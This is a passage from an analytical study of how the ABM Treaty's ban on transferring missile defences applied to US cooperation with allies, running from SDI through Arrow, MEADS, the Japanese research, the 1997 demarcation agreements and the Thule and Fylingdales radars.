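In practice, the United States also had to send information to companies working on parts. A company cannot design a part for a missile defence without knowing how large and sensitive the part must be and what signals it must send to the rest of the system. If the Pentagon's instructions were detailed enough, they could themselves have been a technical description for building an ABM component. If American engineers corrected the company's drawings and returned them, the United States would also have been providing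 a design.

Sending the blueprints to a British defence company must have counted as providing them to Britain. The Pentagon might have replied that a company is not a "State", but that reading would have made Statement G almost useless, because private companies build most Western weapons and their governments can buy what they make.

If a West German company had designed a complete ABM component under an American contract, without using American drawings, West Germany would have gained the means to build one at American expense. But the United States would have transferred only money, which the ban did not cover.

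In the 1985 *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Pentagon promised not to ask allies to do for the United States what the treaty forbade it to do itself. Under that promise, it could not have paid Italy to field-test a space-based interceptor. The treaty did not expressly state this rule, but paying an ally to run a forbidden test would have been hard to reconcile with carrying out the treaty in good faith.

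### A British sensor and an American computer

Suppose a British company builds an infrared sensor that records the heat of missiles in flight. By itself, the sensor only stores data for later study. American computers could turn the data into targets' positions and paths within seconds and pass them to an interceptor. Together, the sensor and the computers could replace an ABM radar, so they would be an ABM component under the traditional reading of the treaty.

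The Pentagon reasoned in a similar way about the Boost Surveillance and Tracking System, an experimental satellite for watching missiles as they were launched. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization said the satellite would not be a prototype of an ABM component, partly because it could not process its data in real time and hand targets to an interceptor. By that reasoning, faster computing could help turn a warning sensor into an ABM component.

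If Britain sells a sensor to the United States and the Americans connect it to their computers on US territory, Article IX does not apply. The treaty's other articles determine where they may test it.

If the United States sends the computers to Britain instead, the case is harder. No finished component crosses a border, because Britain made the sensor and the computers are not a component by themselves. But the shipment gives Britain an ABM component, so it should count as a transfer. When the Pentagon reviewed a laser and the device that aimed its beam, it argued that the two could not substitute for an ABM component whether "separated or combined". If it was right to consider the combination there, it would have to consider the sensor and computers together here.

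If the computers were ordinary machines that Britain could buy anywhere, the important American contribution would be the software and the instructions for connecting them to the sensor. Statement G would probably ban giving Britain either one, even if Article IX allowed the sale of the computers, because American engineers would have written both specially to make an ABM component.

The United States could also keep the computers at home and receive data by satellite from a British-owned sensor in Scotland. It would then have transferred nothing to Britain, and Britain could not run the system without American help. The United States would not have deployed the sensor either, since Britain owned it. Yet an American missile defence would be using a sensor on allied soil. Article IX did not clearly cover this arrangement, because it treated a component as being in one place and belonging to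 one state. If the United States owned the sensor, it would have deployed part of a component abroad, and the treaty's two parties had never agreed whether the ban covered parts of components.

### Why missiles for Britain needed an exemption

The United States did not want a similar ban on the transfer of offensive weapons. In April 1972 its delegation stated that Article IX set no precedent for offensive arms and called their transfer "a far more complex issue, which may require a different solution", according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The delegation did not say why, but Britain was the obvious reason. Under a 1963 agreement, Britain had bought American Polaris missiles for its nuclear submarines. A ban copied from Article IX and Statement G would have stopped the United States from supplying replacement missiles or the designs for them.

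The two sides found a different solution in START, the 1991 treaty that reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. In the *Agreed Statements* annexed to it, they promised not to transfer strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty to other states. They exempted "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations" that existed between a party and another state when the treaty was signed.

The exemption does not name Britain, but it closely fits the British case. By 1991 Britain had agreed to buy Trident missiles to replace Polaris, but its first Trident submarine had not yet entered service. The word "obligations" therefore mattered because it protected deliveries that the United States had promised but not yet made.

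As a result, Britain could keep buying American missiles that did not count towards the American total. Article IX had banned the equivalent transfers of missile defences. The small size of the British force relative to the START limits helps to explain why the Soviet Union could accept the exemption. Britain planned four Trident submarines with 16 missile tubes each, or 64 in all, while START allowed each superpower 1,600 missile launchers and heavy bombers. A hundred ABM launchers in Britain would have doubled the number allowed to the United States.

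START also required each party to base its strategic arms on its own territory, but its rule was more flexible than Article IX. Submarines could visit foreign ports, and heavy bombers could be abroad temporarily. A government had to notify the other side if bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days, or within 48 hours if it had more than 30 abroad at once. ABM launchers and radars had to be fixed structures, so the 1972 negotiators did not need rules on visits.

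Article IX had no exemption for existing cooperation because in 1972 there was none to exempt. No ally had an American ABM system, and the United States had not promised to supply one. An exemption like the one in START would not have covered the SDI partners, because the first of them signed its agreement 13 years after the ABM Treaty.

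## Theatre missile defences shared with allies in the 1990s

Reagan had intended SDI mainly to stop Soviet long-range missiles. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States put more effort into theatre missile defence, which protects troops and allies from the shorter-range missiles of a regional enemy. It worked on such systems with Israel, Germany, Italy and Japan.

The ABM Treaty did not limit theatre defences, so the United States could share them with allies under Article IX. But a defence that could also stop strategic missiles might count as an ABM system, and the treaty did not define which missiles were strategic. Each joint project therefore raised the question whether the United States was helping an ally build a system it had promised not to transfer.

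### Iraq's missiles and the coalition

During the war Iraq fired almost 90 ballistic missiles at Israeli cities and coalition forces, causing more than 300 casualties, according to Sorge's *Legal Implications of United States Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* (1995). One attack killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The missiles were Soviet-designed Scuds whose range Iraqi engineers had extended to about 600 kilometres by lengthening the fuel tanks and reducing the payload.

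Sorge argues that Saddam Hussein was trying to provoke Israel into retaliating, which might have broken up the coalition. The Israeli government seriously considered an attack, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. Experts disagreed about how many Scuds the American Patriot interceptors hit, but Sorge thinks the Patriots' presence reassured Israelis enough to help keep Israel out of the war.

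The United States thus had its own military reason to defend an ally's cities, and it expected the missile threat to grow. In January 1994 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, told Congress that more than 15 countries had ballistic missiles and that perhaps 20 would by 2000, according to *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Greenburg, 1995), a thesis by an American naval officer.

### Where "strategic" began

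In 1972 the negotiators could leave "strategic" undefined because, on the same day as the ABM Treaty, they signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the two countries' offensive missile launchers. They understood strategic missiles to be the ones that agreement covered. For land-based missiles this meant a range of at least 5,500 kilometres, the distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

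That distance did not work for submarines, which could sail close to an enemy's coast before firing, so the two sides agreed on which submarines and launchers to count. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of those submarines carried the Soviet SS-N-5, with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By that precedent, any defence against missiles with a range above 1,400 kilometres might be an ABM system.

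By the 1990s both superpowers had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while other countries had acquired land-based missiles with a longer range than the SS-N-5, such as the CSS-2s that Saudi Arabia bought from China. The old precedent therefore covered weapons that nobody in 1972 had meant by "strategic".

The Pentagon also had its own, stricter rule. In 1972 John Foster, its head of research, told the Senate that a target faster than 2 kilometres per second, or higher than 40 kilometres, would have the flight characteristics of a strategic missile. Officials called these limits the "Foster Box". A test outside them needed a legal review but was not automatically illegal. Greenburg says the United States had never officially discussed the limits with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon chose the speed to suit its plans for testing Patriot, and the altitude to give it grounds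 for challenging Soviet air-defence tests.

### How fast the missiles fly

Range matters to a missile defence mainly because a missile has to fly faster to go further. Once its engine stops, a missile coasts along part of an ellipse around the centre of the Earth. For each range, one path needs the least speed, and a higher or flatter path needs more. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation, and treat the missile as reaching full speed at ground level, the least speed is

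v = √[(2GM/R) × s/(1 + s)], where s = sin(d/2R).

Here d is the range over the ground, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres), M is its mass and G is the gravitational constant. The angle d/2R is in radians. The square root of 2GM/R is 11.2 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth.

For the SS-N-5, d/2R is 1,400 divided by 12,742, or about 0.110, and its sine is almost the same. Dividing 0.110 by 1.110 gives 0.099, whose square root is about 0.314. Multiplying that by 11.2 gives a speed of 3.5 kilometres per second.

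The table applies the formula to other ranges. The last column shows how long a warhead at that speed would take to cover 300 kilometres, which is roughly how long a defence would have if its radar detected the warhead at that distance.

| Missile | Range (km) | Least speed (km/s) | Time to cover 300 km (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's modified Scud | 600 | 2.4 | 126 |
| Soviet SS-N-5, from submarines | 1,400 | 3.5 | 85 |
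| Saudi CSS-2 | 2,200 | 4.3 | 70 |
| Soviet SS-N-6, from submarines | 3,000 | 4.9 | 62 |
| Longest-range theatre missile under the 1997 agreements | 3,500 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Shortest-range strategic missile on land | 5,500 | 6.1 | 49 |
| A typical intercontinental missile | 10,000 | 7.2 | 42 |

A defence that could stop the CSS-2 would have had more than enough time to stop the SS-N-5, which both sides had counted as strategic. Against the SS-N-6, it would have had about eight seconds less than against the CSS-2 and would probably have protected a smaller area, but it could still have hit some of the SS-N-6 missiles.

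Some arms control analysts extended this argument to intercontinental missiles. They said that a defence tested against targets travelling at 5 kilometres per second would still be fairly effective at 7, because its performance would fall gradually as targets became faster. Speed is only part of the problem, since a strategic missile may also carry decoys or several warheads. But the analysts were right that there is no natural boundary between theatre and strategic defence, so the two governments had to choose a boundary themselves.

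By these figures, the Foster Box had also become outdated. A missile with a top speed of 2 kilometres per second can fly only about 420 kilometres, so a test against a copy of the Scuds that had just hit Israel would have needed a special review.

### Arrow and the American satellites

The Israeli Arrow interceptor had begun under SDI. The United States and Israel signed an agreement on it in 1988, but Israel at first refused to commit to buying the system. Iraq's threats and then its attacks made the project much more important to Israel.

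The United States provided 80 per cent of the money under the first contract for Israel's Arrow missile and 72 per cent under a follow-on contract in 1991. *U.S.-Israel Arrow/ACES Program* (1993), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, shows that these figures understate the American contribution, because Israel paid much of its share out of American military aid. Only $26.1 million of the $487.6 million in the two contracts, about 5 per cent, was Israel's own money. The American share later fell, as Israel began paying for the rest of the system. The Arms Control Association put the American share at about $600 million of an estimated $1.6 billion for a programme that included two batteries.

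The United States also approved exports of infrared detectors, accelerometers, propellants, composite materials and computer parts. American contractors helped to analyse the design of the seeker, the device that guides the missile to its target, and to simulate interceptions. If Arrow had been an ABM system, some of this design work might well have broken Agreed Statement G, and the hardware exports would have revived the SDI dispute over whether Article IX covered parts.

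Spring (1991), an American supporter of Arrow, raised the Article IX question that July in *Defending Israel Against Missile Attack*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He pointed out that Arrow needed American satellites to warn it of a launch. He argued that if Arrow could shoot down the Saudi CSS-2, it could also shoot down the Soviet SS-N-6, so it might count as an ABM system. Linking it to the satellites could then violate the ban on transfers. He wanted Congress to order the Pentagon to arrange the link anyway, and was prepared to see the United States leave the treaty over it.

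Spring was right that the treaty's boundary was unclear, but his comparison was too simple. He gave the CSS-2 a range of 1,360 miles, or about 2,200 kilometres. At that range it was slower than the SS-N-6, so a defence that could stop the CSS-2 might have had difficulty stopping the SS-N-6. The Congressional Research Service gave the Chinese version a range of 3,500 kilometres and a speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which would better support his comparison.

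His argument about the satellites was weaker. They would have remained under American control, and Israel would have received only information. A warning that a missile has left western Iraq and will land near Haifa is neither an ABM component nor a technical description for building one. If the data had been precise enough to guide an interceptor, the satellite might have been doing the job of an ABM radar, but then Article V, which banned ABM components in space, would already have prohibited it. If Arrow was an ABM system, the parts and design help that the United States had been sending since 1988 were a more serious problem than the warning data.

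Spring acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the link would break the treaty. He raised the question to argue against the treaty, and he cited no Soviet complaint.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office examined Arrow at the request of Senator Robert Byrd, who opposed further American funding for it. The auditors looked at the programme's cost and risks, Israel's record on unauthorised sales of American technology, and American supervision. They did not examine compliance with the ABM Treaty, but their findings on supervision are directly relevant to how a government could enforce a ban on transfers.

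The auditors found that the United States had "inadequate control" over the technology and money it had supplied. Israel had promised to respect restrictions on using and passing on American technology, but no American agency checked whether it did. Officials at the State Department and the Pentagon's missile defence office told the auditors that checking was not their job.

The records were also poor. The auditors found 120 applications for export licences connected with Arrow, but the army office managing the project knew of only 68. Nobody could search the State Department's database for the word "Arrow". American companies had shipped 33 focal plane arrays, the sensitive infrared detectors in Arrow's seeker, but the army had recorded 30.

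There was also a dispute about which of Arrow's technology was American. Israel Aircraft Industries, which built Arrow, at first claimed that all the technology it had brought to the project was Israeli. Yet Israeli officials accepted that Arrow's central computer was based on technology from the Lavi, a fighter aircraft that the United States had funded. The auditors admitted that it was hard to say at what point modified American technology stopped being American.

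Israel strongly denied passing the technology to others, according to JTA's *Israel Denies Report's Suggestion It Shared Arrow Missile Technology*. The unclassified audit does not prove that it did, since the government classified the section on Israel's record, but it shows that Washington could not fully account for what it had sent to Israel. Moscow could have learned far less about the project from satellites than the United States knew, so Russia would have had little chance of checking the transfers itself.

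Congress continued to support Arrow. In June 1994 the missile intercepted a target, and President Clinton certified that Israel was complying with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile exports. Further work depended on this certification, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. Like the audit, the certification concerned what Israel might sell to others.

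### Negotiating a boundary

In 1993 the Clinton administration asked Russia to agree on a line between theatre and strategic defence. It proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. This would have allowed defences against the CSS-2 missile.

Russia objected to the word "demonstrated". It feared that the United States would build a theatre defence that could stop Russian strategic missiles but never test it against one. It therefore wanted to limit the interceptor's speed to 3 kilometres per second, because a faster interceptor can usually reach more distant targets and protect a larger area. That limit would have allowed THAAD, the American army's most advanced theatre system, whose interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but not the faster missiles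 that the navy was considering.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia also initially proposed limiting target speed to 3 kilometres per second and target range to 3,500 kilometres. These figures are inconsistent, because a missile with a top speed of 3 kilometres per second can fly only about 1,000 kilometres. Greenburg reports that Russia had accepted 5 kilometres per second as the dividing line for targets.

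In 1994 the Clinton administration offered to accept the interceptor limit for land-based systems if it could test a few faster naval missiles each year. Republicans in Congress objected that this would extend the treaty's limits from strategic to theatre defence, and the administration withdrew the offer. Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, settled the main points at Helsinki in March 1997.

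### The 1997 agreements

The five states that signed the succession memorandum on 26 September 1997 also signed two agreed statements, which divided theatre defences by interceptor speed. The Arms Control Association published the texts.

| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
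| Longest target range allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Effect | The parties treat the system as complying with Article VI(a) | Each party judges whether its own system complies |
| Interceptors in space | Not covered | Banned |

The speed of 3 kilometres per second was only a dividing line, and a party could build faster interceptors. The target limits roughly match the formula above, which gives 5.2 kilometres per second for a range of 3,500 kilometres if the missile reaches full speed at ground level. A missile whose engine stops at an altitude of 100 kilometres needs only about 5.0 kilometres per second.

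A separate agreement required the parties to exchange data each year on their more advanced theatre systems and to give ten days' notice of tests against ballistic targets. It listed THAAD, the US Navy's Theater Wide system and the S-300V, which Russia, Belarus and Ukraine all had, but it did not list Arrow.

Neither statement mentioned Article IX, Agreed Statement G or allies. The succession memorandum lifted the ban on transfers, but only among the four former Soviet republics that signed it.

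The First Agreed Statement would still have helped the United States to share slower systems. If an interceptor stayed within the statement's limits, the parties would treat it as having no capability against strategic missiles and as never tested in an ABM mode. Russia would then have had little basis for calling it an ABM component, and Article IX banned only the transfer of ABM systems and their components. Washington could have sold THAAD to an ally, or supplied the drawings, with little legal risk.

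The statement was also relevant to warning data. Russia had wanted to ban space-based sensors that tracked targets or guided theatre interceptors, and the United States had refused. An American fact sheet in *Disarmament Diplomacy*'s "Agreements on ABM & START Treaties" (1997) said that slower systems could use "space-based cueing and external sensor support". The fact sheet was about the parties' own systems, but it greatly weakened Spring's argument. If the United States could connect its satellites to its own theatre defence without turning it into an ABM system, the same connection should not have changed the status of an Israeli one.

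The statement did not clearly cover Arrow, because it applied to interceptors that a party had developed, declared or tested for theatre defence, and Israel was not a party. The United States could probably have brought Arrow within the statement by declaring it a theatre interceptor. But the agreements did not settle what would follow if Israel later tested Arrow, without American involvement, against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second. The United States could have said that it had not carried out the test. Russia could have replied that Arrow was now a type of missile tested against strategic targets, and that any further American help was a transfer of ABM technology.

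The agreed statements were also vague about defending allies from American bases or ships. In the Second Agreed Statement, the parties said that the scale of a party's deployments would be consistent with the missile programmes "confronting that Party". Read literally, this would not have justified an American deployment against missiles that threatened only Japan. In practice, the United States could have argued that such missiles also threatened its troops there.

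### Why the agreements never took effect

The demarcation agreements could enter into force only together with the succession memorandum, which the United States never ratified. Clinton left office without sending any of them to the Senate.

The agreements had critics on both sides in Washington. Some Republicans feared that the administration would make its theatre defences weaker than the agreements required, to avoid arguments with Russia. Supporters of the ABM Treaty thought the agreements too permissive. The parties had promised that their theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. Critics took this to mean that a defence was acceptable as long as it could not stop enough missiles to undermine deterrence. Article VI, by contrast, barred a party from giving even one theatre interceptor a capability against strategic missiles.

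The US Congress had already stated a similar standard in the defence authorisation act for 1996: the treaty should cover theatre systems only if tested against a target that exceeded 5 kilometres per second or a range of 3,500 kilometres. This did not bind Russia, but it made the Foster Box less of an obstacle to American projects.

### MEADS with Germany and Italy

The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) was a mobile system to protect armies in the field from aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. It grew out of an American project to replace the Hawk air-defence missile. Germany, which also needed to replace its Hawks, asked to join, and France and Italy followed, according to Lopez, Nativi and Doyle. The Washington Institute put the original American share of the cost at 50 per cent and the French and German shares at 20 per cent each. After France left, the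 United States paid 60 per cent, Germany 25 and Italy 15.

The MEADS partners planned to design the system together, which involved the kind of exchange that Agreed Statement G banned for ABM systems. But MEADS was the easiest of the three projects to defend under the treaty. It covered a limited area, and the Congressional Research Service listed it among the programmes that fell within the First Agreed Statement. Greenburg says that American supporters of the treaty had doubts about three theatre systems under development (THAAD, the navy's wide-area system and an air-launched interceptor), but he mentions no such doubts about MEADS.

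The allies' main complaint was that the United States shared too little. MEADS was to use the latest Patriot missile, PAC-3, and the Pentagon had put some of the missile's electronics in sealed boxes that would destroy their contents if opened. *Air Defense* (Cole, 1999), a short news item that does not give its source, reports that Germany and Italy threatened to leave unless Washington handed over all the technology. The Pentagon said it had reduced the number of boxes but could not remove them all, because foreign spies might infiltrate the German and Italian armed forces.

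This dispute was about military secrets, not Article IX. If PAC-3 had been an ABM interceptor, delivering it to Germany would have been a transfer banned by Article IX, even if the sealed boxes had kept German engineers from learning how it worked.

### Interceptor research with Japan

In August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 missile over Japan. On 16 August 1999 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly research Navy Theater Wide, a system of warship-based interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Japan Formalize TMD Cooperation*. The report gives the North Korean missile a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, which implies a speed of about 3.6 to 4.1 kilometres per second, slightly faster than the old SS-N-5.

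Japan and the United States were to work on an infrared sensor, a warhead that destroys its target by collision, a second-stage rocket motor and a lightweight nose cone. They planned analysis, preliminary designs and experiments to reduce technical risks. Wright and MacDonald (2000), in *Japan and the Navy Theater-Wide Missile Defense System*, say Japan had joined the second phase of the project, while the United States was developing the first. They think Japan joined partly out of fear of North Korean and Chinese missiles and partly to be a good ally.

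The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1999) called the four items "sub-components". In the SDI years the Pentagon had argued that the treaty did not limit such parts. It may have chosen the word for that reason, but "sub-component" is also an ordinary term for a part such as a nose cone.

Navy Theater Wide was the hardest of the three projects to reconcile with the treaty. Its interceptor would reportedly fly at just under 4.5 kilometres per second, so even the 1997 agreements, had they been in force, would have left the United States to judge whether it complied. The United States had certified the system's 1997 design as compliant before Japan joined, and would presumably have had to review the improved missile.

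If that missile had turned out to be an ABM interceptor, Article IX would have banned the United States from transferring its designs to Japan. Article V would also have banned the United States from developing it at all, because it was sea-based. Both articles would have applied to MEADS too if it had been an ABM system, since Article V also banned the development of mobile land-based systems.

The arguments about Japan's role mostly concerned rules other than Article IX. Li (2000), in *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime*, treated Japan's role as a question of missile exports, because rocket motors and guidance sensors can also be used in offensive missiles. In Japan, critics asked whether the work would break the constitution's implied ban on defending other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Japan-U.S. Cooperation on Ballistic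 Missile Defense*, they became more worried after President Bush made plans that required leaving the ABM Treaty, which the Japanese government had long regarded as important for stability.

### Did Russia complain?

Russia does not appear to have lodged an Article IX complaint about Arrow, MEADS or the research with Japan. The Congressional Research Service's detailed account of Russian demands during the demarcation talks lists limits on interceptor speed, radar power, sensors in space, and the number and location of theatre defences. It mentions no demand that the United States stop sharing theatre defences with allies. Russia could still have complained privately in the Standing Consultative Commission.

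Russia had little reason to make transfer a separate issue, because its concern was whether American theatre defences could stop its strategic missiles. If it won limits on the interceptors themselves, allies could receive only the limited versions. A broad definition of an ABM system might also have caused trouble for Russia, because there were S-300V systems in Belarus and Ukraine as well as in Russia.

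The Article IX argument about theatre defence therefore seems to have stayed largely within American politics. Its best-known advocate, Spring, used it to argue that the treaty was harmful.

### Were the allies left exposed?

Spring argued that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen the spread of missiles, and that the treaty unintentionally left the United States and its allies open to attack by third countries. Greenburg replied that the treaty regulated national missile defence but not theatre defence. He thought the United States only needed to revise the Foster Box, which it could do without asking Russia.

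The record mostly supports Greenburg. Israel, Germany, Italy and Japan joined theatre missile defence projects while the treaty was in force, and none of the projects ended because of it. Arrow was late, but it had also failed several tests. The auditors counted its first three flights as unsuccessful, although the Wilson Center describes the first as a success.

The Arms Control Association (2002) reported that General Ronald Kadish, who ran American missile defence when the treaty ended, presented its end as an opportunity for allies to join work on strategic defence. He noted that the treaty had banned sharing "blueprint data" on strategic defence systems. By then the four allies were already working with the United States on theatre defence.

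Spring had a better case for the period before 1997, when the United States had no agreed standard for defences against missiles like the CSS-2. In 1994 its negotiators offered to limit the speed of land-based theatre interceptors, which they would have had no reason to do without the treaty. Such uncertainty can make a government cautious even when no rule forbids what it wants to build, though it is hard to show how much capability the allies lost as a result.

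The limit of 3,500 kilometres was generous for the threats these allies faced. Pyongyang is about 1,300 kilometres from Tokyo, Tehran about 1,600 from Tel Aviv, and Tripoli about 2,200 from Berlin. A missile fired on an ordinary path between the cities in any of these pairs would have been well within the 1997 limits. The treaty left the allies open to Russia's strategic missiles, but it also left the United States open to them, as its negotiators had intended.

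## Allied radars in a national missile defence, and what followed the treaty's end

The dispute of the 1980s had been about where the United States could put a warning radar. In 1999 the Clinton administration planned to use the radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, to help guide interceptors. This would make both radars parts of an ABM system, and because they were abroad, Article IX would apply to them directly.

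The plan, which officials called national missile defence, was meant to protect the whole United States against a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. Article I banned any such defence, so the administration hoped to persuade Russia to amend the treaty.

### What the plan put on allied soil

The Pentagon planned to build the national missile defence system in three stages, each with more equipment in allied countries. Lisbeth Gronlund and George Lewis, American missile defence specialists, described the plan in the Arms Control Association's *How a Limited National Missile Defense Would Impact the ABM Treaty*.

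| Stage | Interceptors | New or altered radars in allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 in Alaska, raised to 100 in October 1999 | Upgraded warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| Second | 100 in Alaska | X-band radars beside the warning radars in Greenland and Britain |
| Third | 250 in Alaska and North Dakota | An X-band radar in South Korea, and possibly a new warning radar there |

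An X-band radar uses short radio waves, at about 10 gigahertz, and can show an object in much finer detail than a warning radar. The Pentagon designed these radars specifically for missile defence, so putting one in Greenland would have clearly breached Article IX. Upgrading the existing radars was less clearly a breach, because their buildings and antennas would change little.

### How software could make an ABM radar

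A warning radar has to detect that missiles are coming and estimate how many there are and where they will land, so an error of several kilometres hardly matters. The planned interceptor, however, was to destroy a warhead by hitting it. It had its own sensor for the last part of the flight but could change course only a little, so the radars had to guide it to nearly the right place.

The radars at Thule and Fylingdales work at about 435 megahertz, a wavelength of 69 centimetres. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 25.6 metres wide, that is about 0.027 radians, or 1.5 degrees. At 3,000 kilometres, the beam is 81 kilometres across. Suppose the radar can locate an object in one look to within a twentieth of the beam's width, or about 4 kilometres.

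The radar can reduce this error by taking repeated measurements. If the errors are random, averaging n measurements divides the error by the square root of n, so a hundred measurements would reduce a 4-kilometre error to about 400 metres. The warhead moves between measurements, but it coasts along a predictable path, so a computer can fit all the measurements to that path. Longer tracking also gives a better estimate of speed, which matters because an error of 10 metres per second puts the predicted position off by 6 kilometres after ten minutes.

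Software controls where a phased array's beam points and how long it stays there. New programs and faster computers can therefore make the same antenna track a few objects much more accurately.

The accurate track then has to reach the interceptor. Thule and Fylingdales already sent warnings to North America. After the upgrade they would also send repeated updates of each object's position and velocity to computers that could calculate an intercept point and launch an interceptor from Alaska. The radars would then do the tracking that the negotiators of 1972 had expected an ABM radar to do.

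A radar's legal status would have changed once its data were good enough to direct an interceptor and the United States had connected it for that purpose. A data link alone would not have been enough, because a message that a missile has left Iran and is heading for Boston is only a warning, however fast it arrives.

Washington could have argued that Article II covered only radars "constructed and deployed" for an ABM role, and that Raytheon had built these two for early warning. But Article VI(a) separately banned giving a warning radar the capability to counter strategic missiles. And under the treaty's rule on types of radar, an interception test with the similar radar at Beale, California, alone might have made the radars abroad ABM components too.

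Gronlund and Lewis concluded that the upgraded radars would violate Article IX. Spring (2001), in *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense*, agreed, although he wanted to end the treaty and they wanted to save it. He relied on the ban on transfers, which fits Fylingdales better than Thule. The Royal Air Force operates Fylingdales, so an upgrade would have put an ABM radar under British control. The United States would have kept control of the Thule radar, so the ban on deployment abroad was the relevant one there.

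The upgraded radars would still have been poor at telling warheads from decoys. A radar can separate two objects along its line of sight only if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is its signal's bandwidth. The warning radars' whole band is about 30 megahertz wide, so the minimum separation is 5 metres, which is longer than a typical warhead. A 1-gigahertz bandwidth, which is feasible at X-band, reduces it to 15 centimetres. This is why the later stages included X-band radars. But the treaty banned ABM components abroad regardless of how well they worked.

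### The draft protocol of January 2000

John Holum, the senior American negotiator, presented proposed changes to Russian officials in Geneva on 19–21 January 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists obtained a Russian version and published an English translation in April. The text appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*. The American government neither confirmed nor denied its authenticity, and the exact wording may have changed in translation.

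The draft would have let each country defend its whole territory with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, all in one area with a radius of no more than 150 kilometres. This would have replaced the local defence that the treaty already allowed. Each country could also have built one new ABM radar anywhere on its territory.

The clause on existing radars allowed the two countries, "with regard to" Articles VI(a) and IX, to convert any warning radar "in existence on December 1, 1999" to perform ABM functions, provided that it supported the new limited defence. The American notes for the talks listed five radars for conversion, including Thule and Fylingdales. This is good evidence that American lawyers thought the upgrades would otherwise breach Article IX, or at least that Russia could plausibly say so.

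The exemption did not cover X-band radars in Greenland, Britain or South Korea, because the one additional radar had to be on national territory. It also did not let the United States station interceptors abroad or give an ally the designs for them. Article VI(b), the basis of the Soviet complaint about both radars, was not mentioned, presumably because Washington still held that the old sites were lawful.

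Russia would have gained the same right to convert its radars, including those at Gabala in Azerbaijan and Balkhash in Kazakhstan.

The draft also provided for inspections, but mainly to count launchers and interceptors. For a warning radar, each side had to give only the radar's name and coordinates. Either side could ask to visit a site that worried it, and the other could refuse. Because Denmark and Britain were not to be parties, the draft did not cover what would happen if the United States agreed to a visit and the host country objected.

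The Americans told Russia that they expected to ask for further changes. Either party could demand new negotiations after 1 March 2001, and an accompanying statement said these might include "a reconsideration of Article IX and Agreed Statement G" to allow more international cooperation. So although the Clinton administration wanted to keep the treaty, it expected the ban on sharing missile defences to become an obstacle.

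### Why Russia refused

Russia rejected any amendment that would allow a national defence. The reasons listed in the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* had little to do with allies. Russian officials doubted that North Korea or Iran would soon be able to hit the United States. They also thought Washington could easily enlarge the system, and feared that the United States might one day strike Russia first and use the defence to stop Russia's weakened retaliation.

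The United States answered in its notes that 100 interceptors could destroy 20 to 25 warheads at best, while Russia would still have more than a thousand. Gronlund and Lewis thought this answer failed to consider that an American first strike might leave Russia with only tens or low hundreds of warheads, and that the radars and satellites of the later stages could support many more interceptors than the first 100.

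Russia also had little reason to accept the changes on offer when the Americans had already announced that they would seek more. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, compared amending the treaty in phases to cutting off a dog's tail "an inch at a time".

Even if Russia had accepted Clinton's proposed agreement, the Senate might not have approved it. *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese 2000) reports that 25 Republican senators told Clinton in April that the agreement had "little hope" of approval, because they considered one site too few. Supporters of the ABM Treaty also objected. Keeny (2000) wrote in *NMD Double-Talk* that the draft would "legalize precisely what the treaty was designed to prohibit."

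On 1 September 2000, Clinton put off deployment. Two of the three interception tests had failed, and he said he lacked confidence in the technology.

### The hosts' conditions

Denmark had to consider the use of the Thule radar before the United States had requested anything. In a debate on 25 February, recorded in Folketinget's *58. møde* (2000), the foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, told Parliament that the use of Thule must not conflict with international agreements and that there was no question of putting interceptors there. Holger K. Nielsen, a left-wing party leader, asked whether the government still felt bound by Parliament's 1987 resolution against using the radar in an ABM system.

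Greenland's home-rule government went further. Hans-Pavia Rosing, a Greenlandic member of the Danish Parliament, read out its statement from the previous November, in which the government said it could not support an upgrade if the plans broke the ABM Treaty or if the Americans went ahead unilaterally.

These conditions gave Article IX some force in countries that had not signed the treaty. In the 1980s Denmark and Britain had largely accepted the American reading, partly because the treaty's wording was disputed. In 2000 the Americans themselves said that the system would violate the treaty, so Denmark could refuse without having to interpret the treaty itself. But if the United States withdrew from the treaty, Denmark's stated objection would disappear, though Greenland's objection to unilateral action would remain.

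Tony Blair's British government avoided committing itself while the treaty was in force, saying it had not received a formal request. It shared the unease among European allies. Alexander Vershbow, the American ambassador to NATO, addressed that unease in a speech published by the Center for Strategic Decision Research. The worries he listed included a less stable nuclear balance and a weaker link between American and European security.

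### The decision to withdraw

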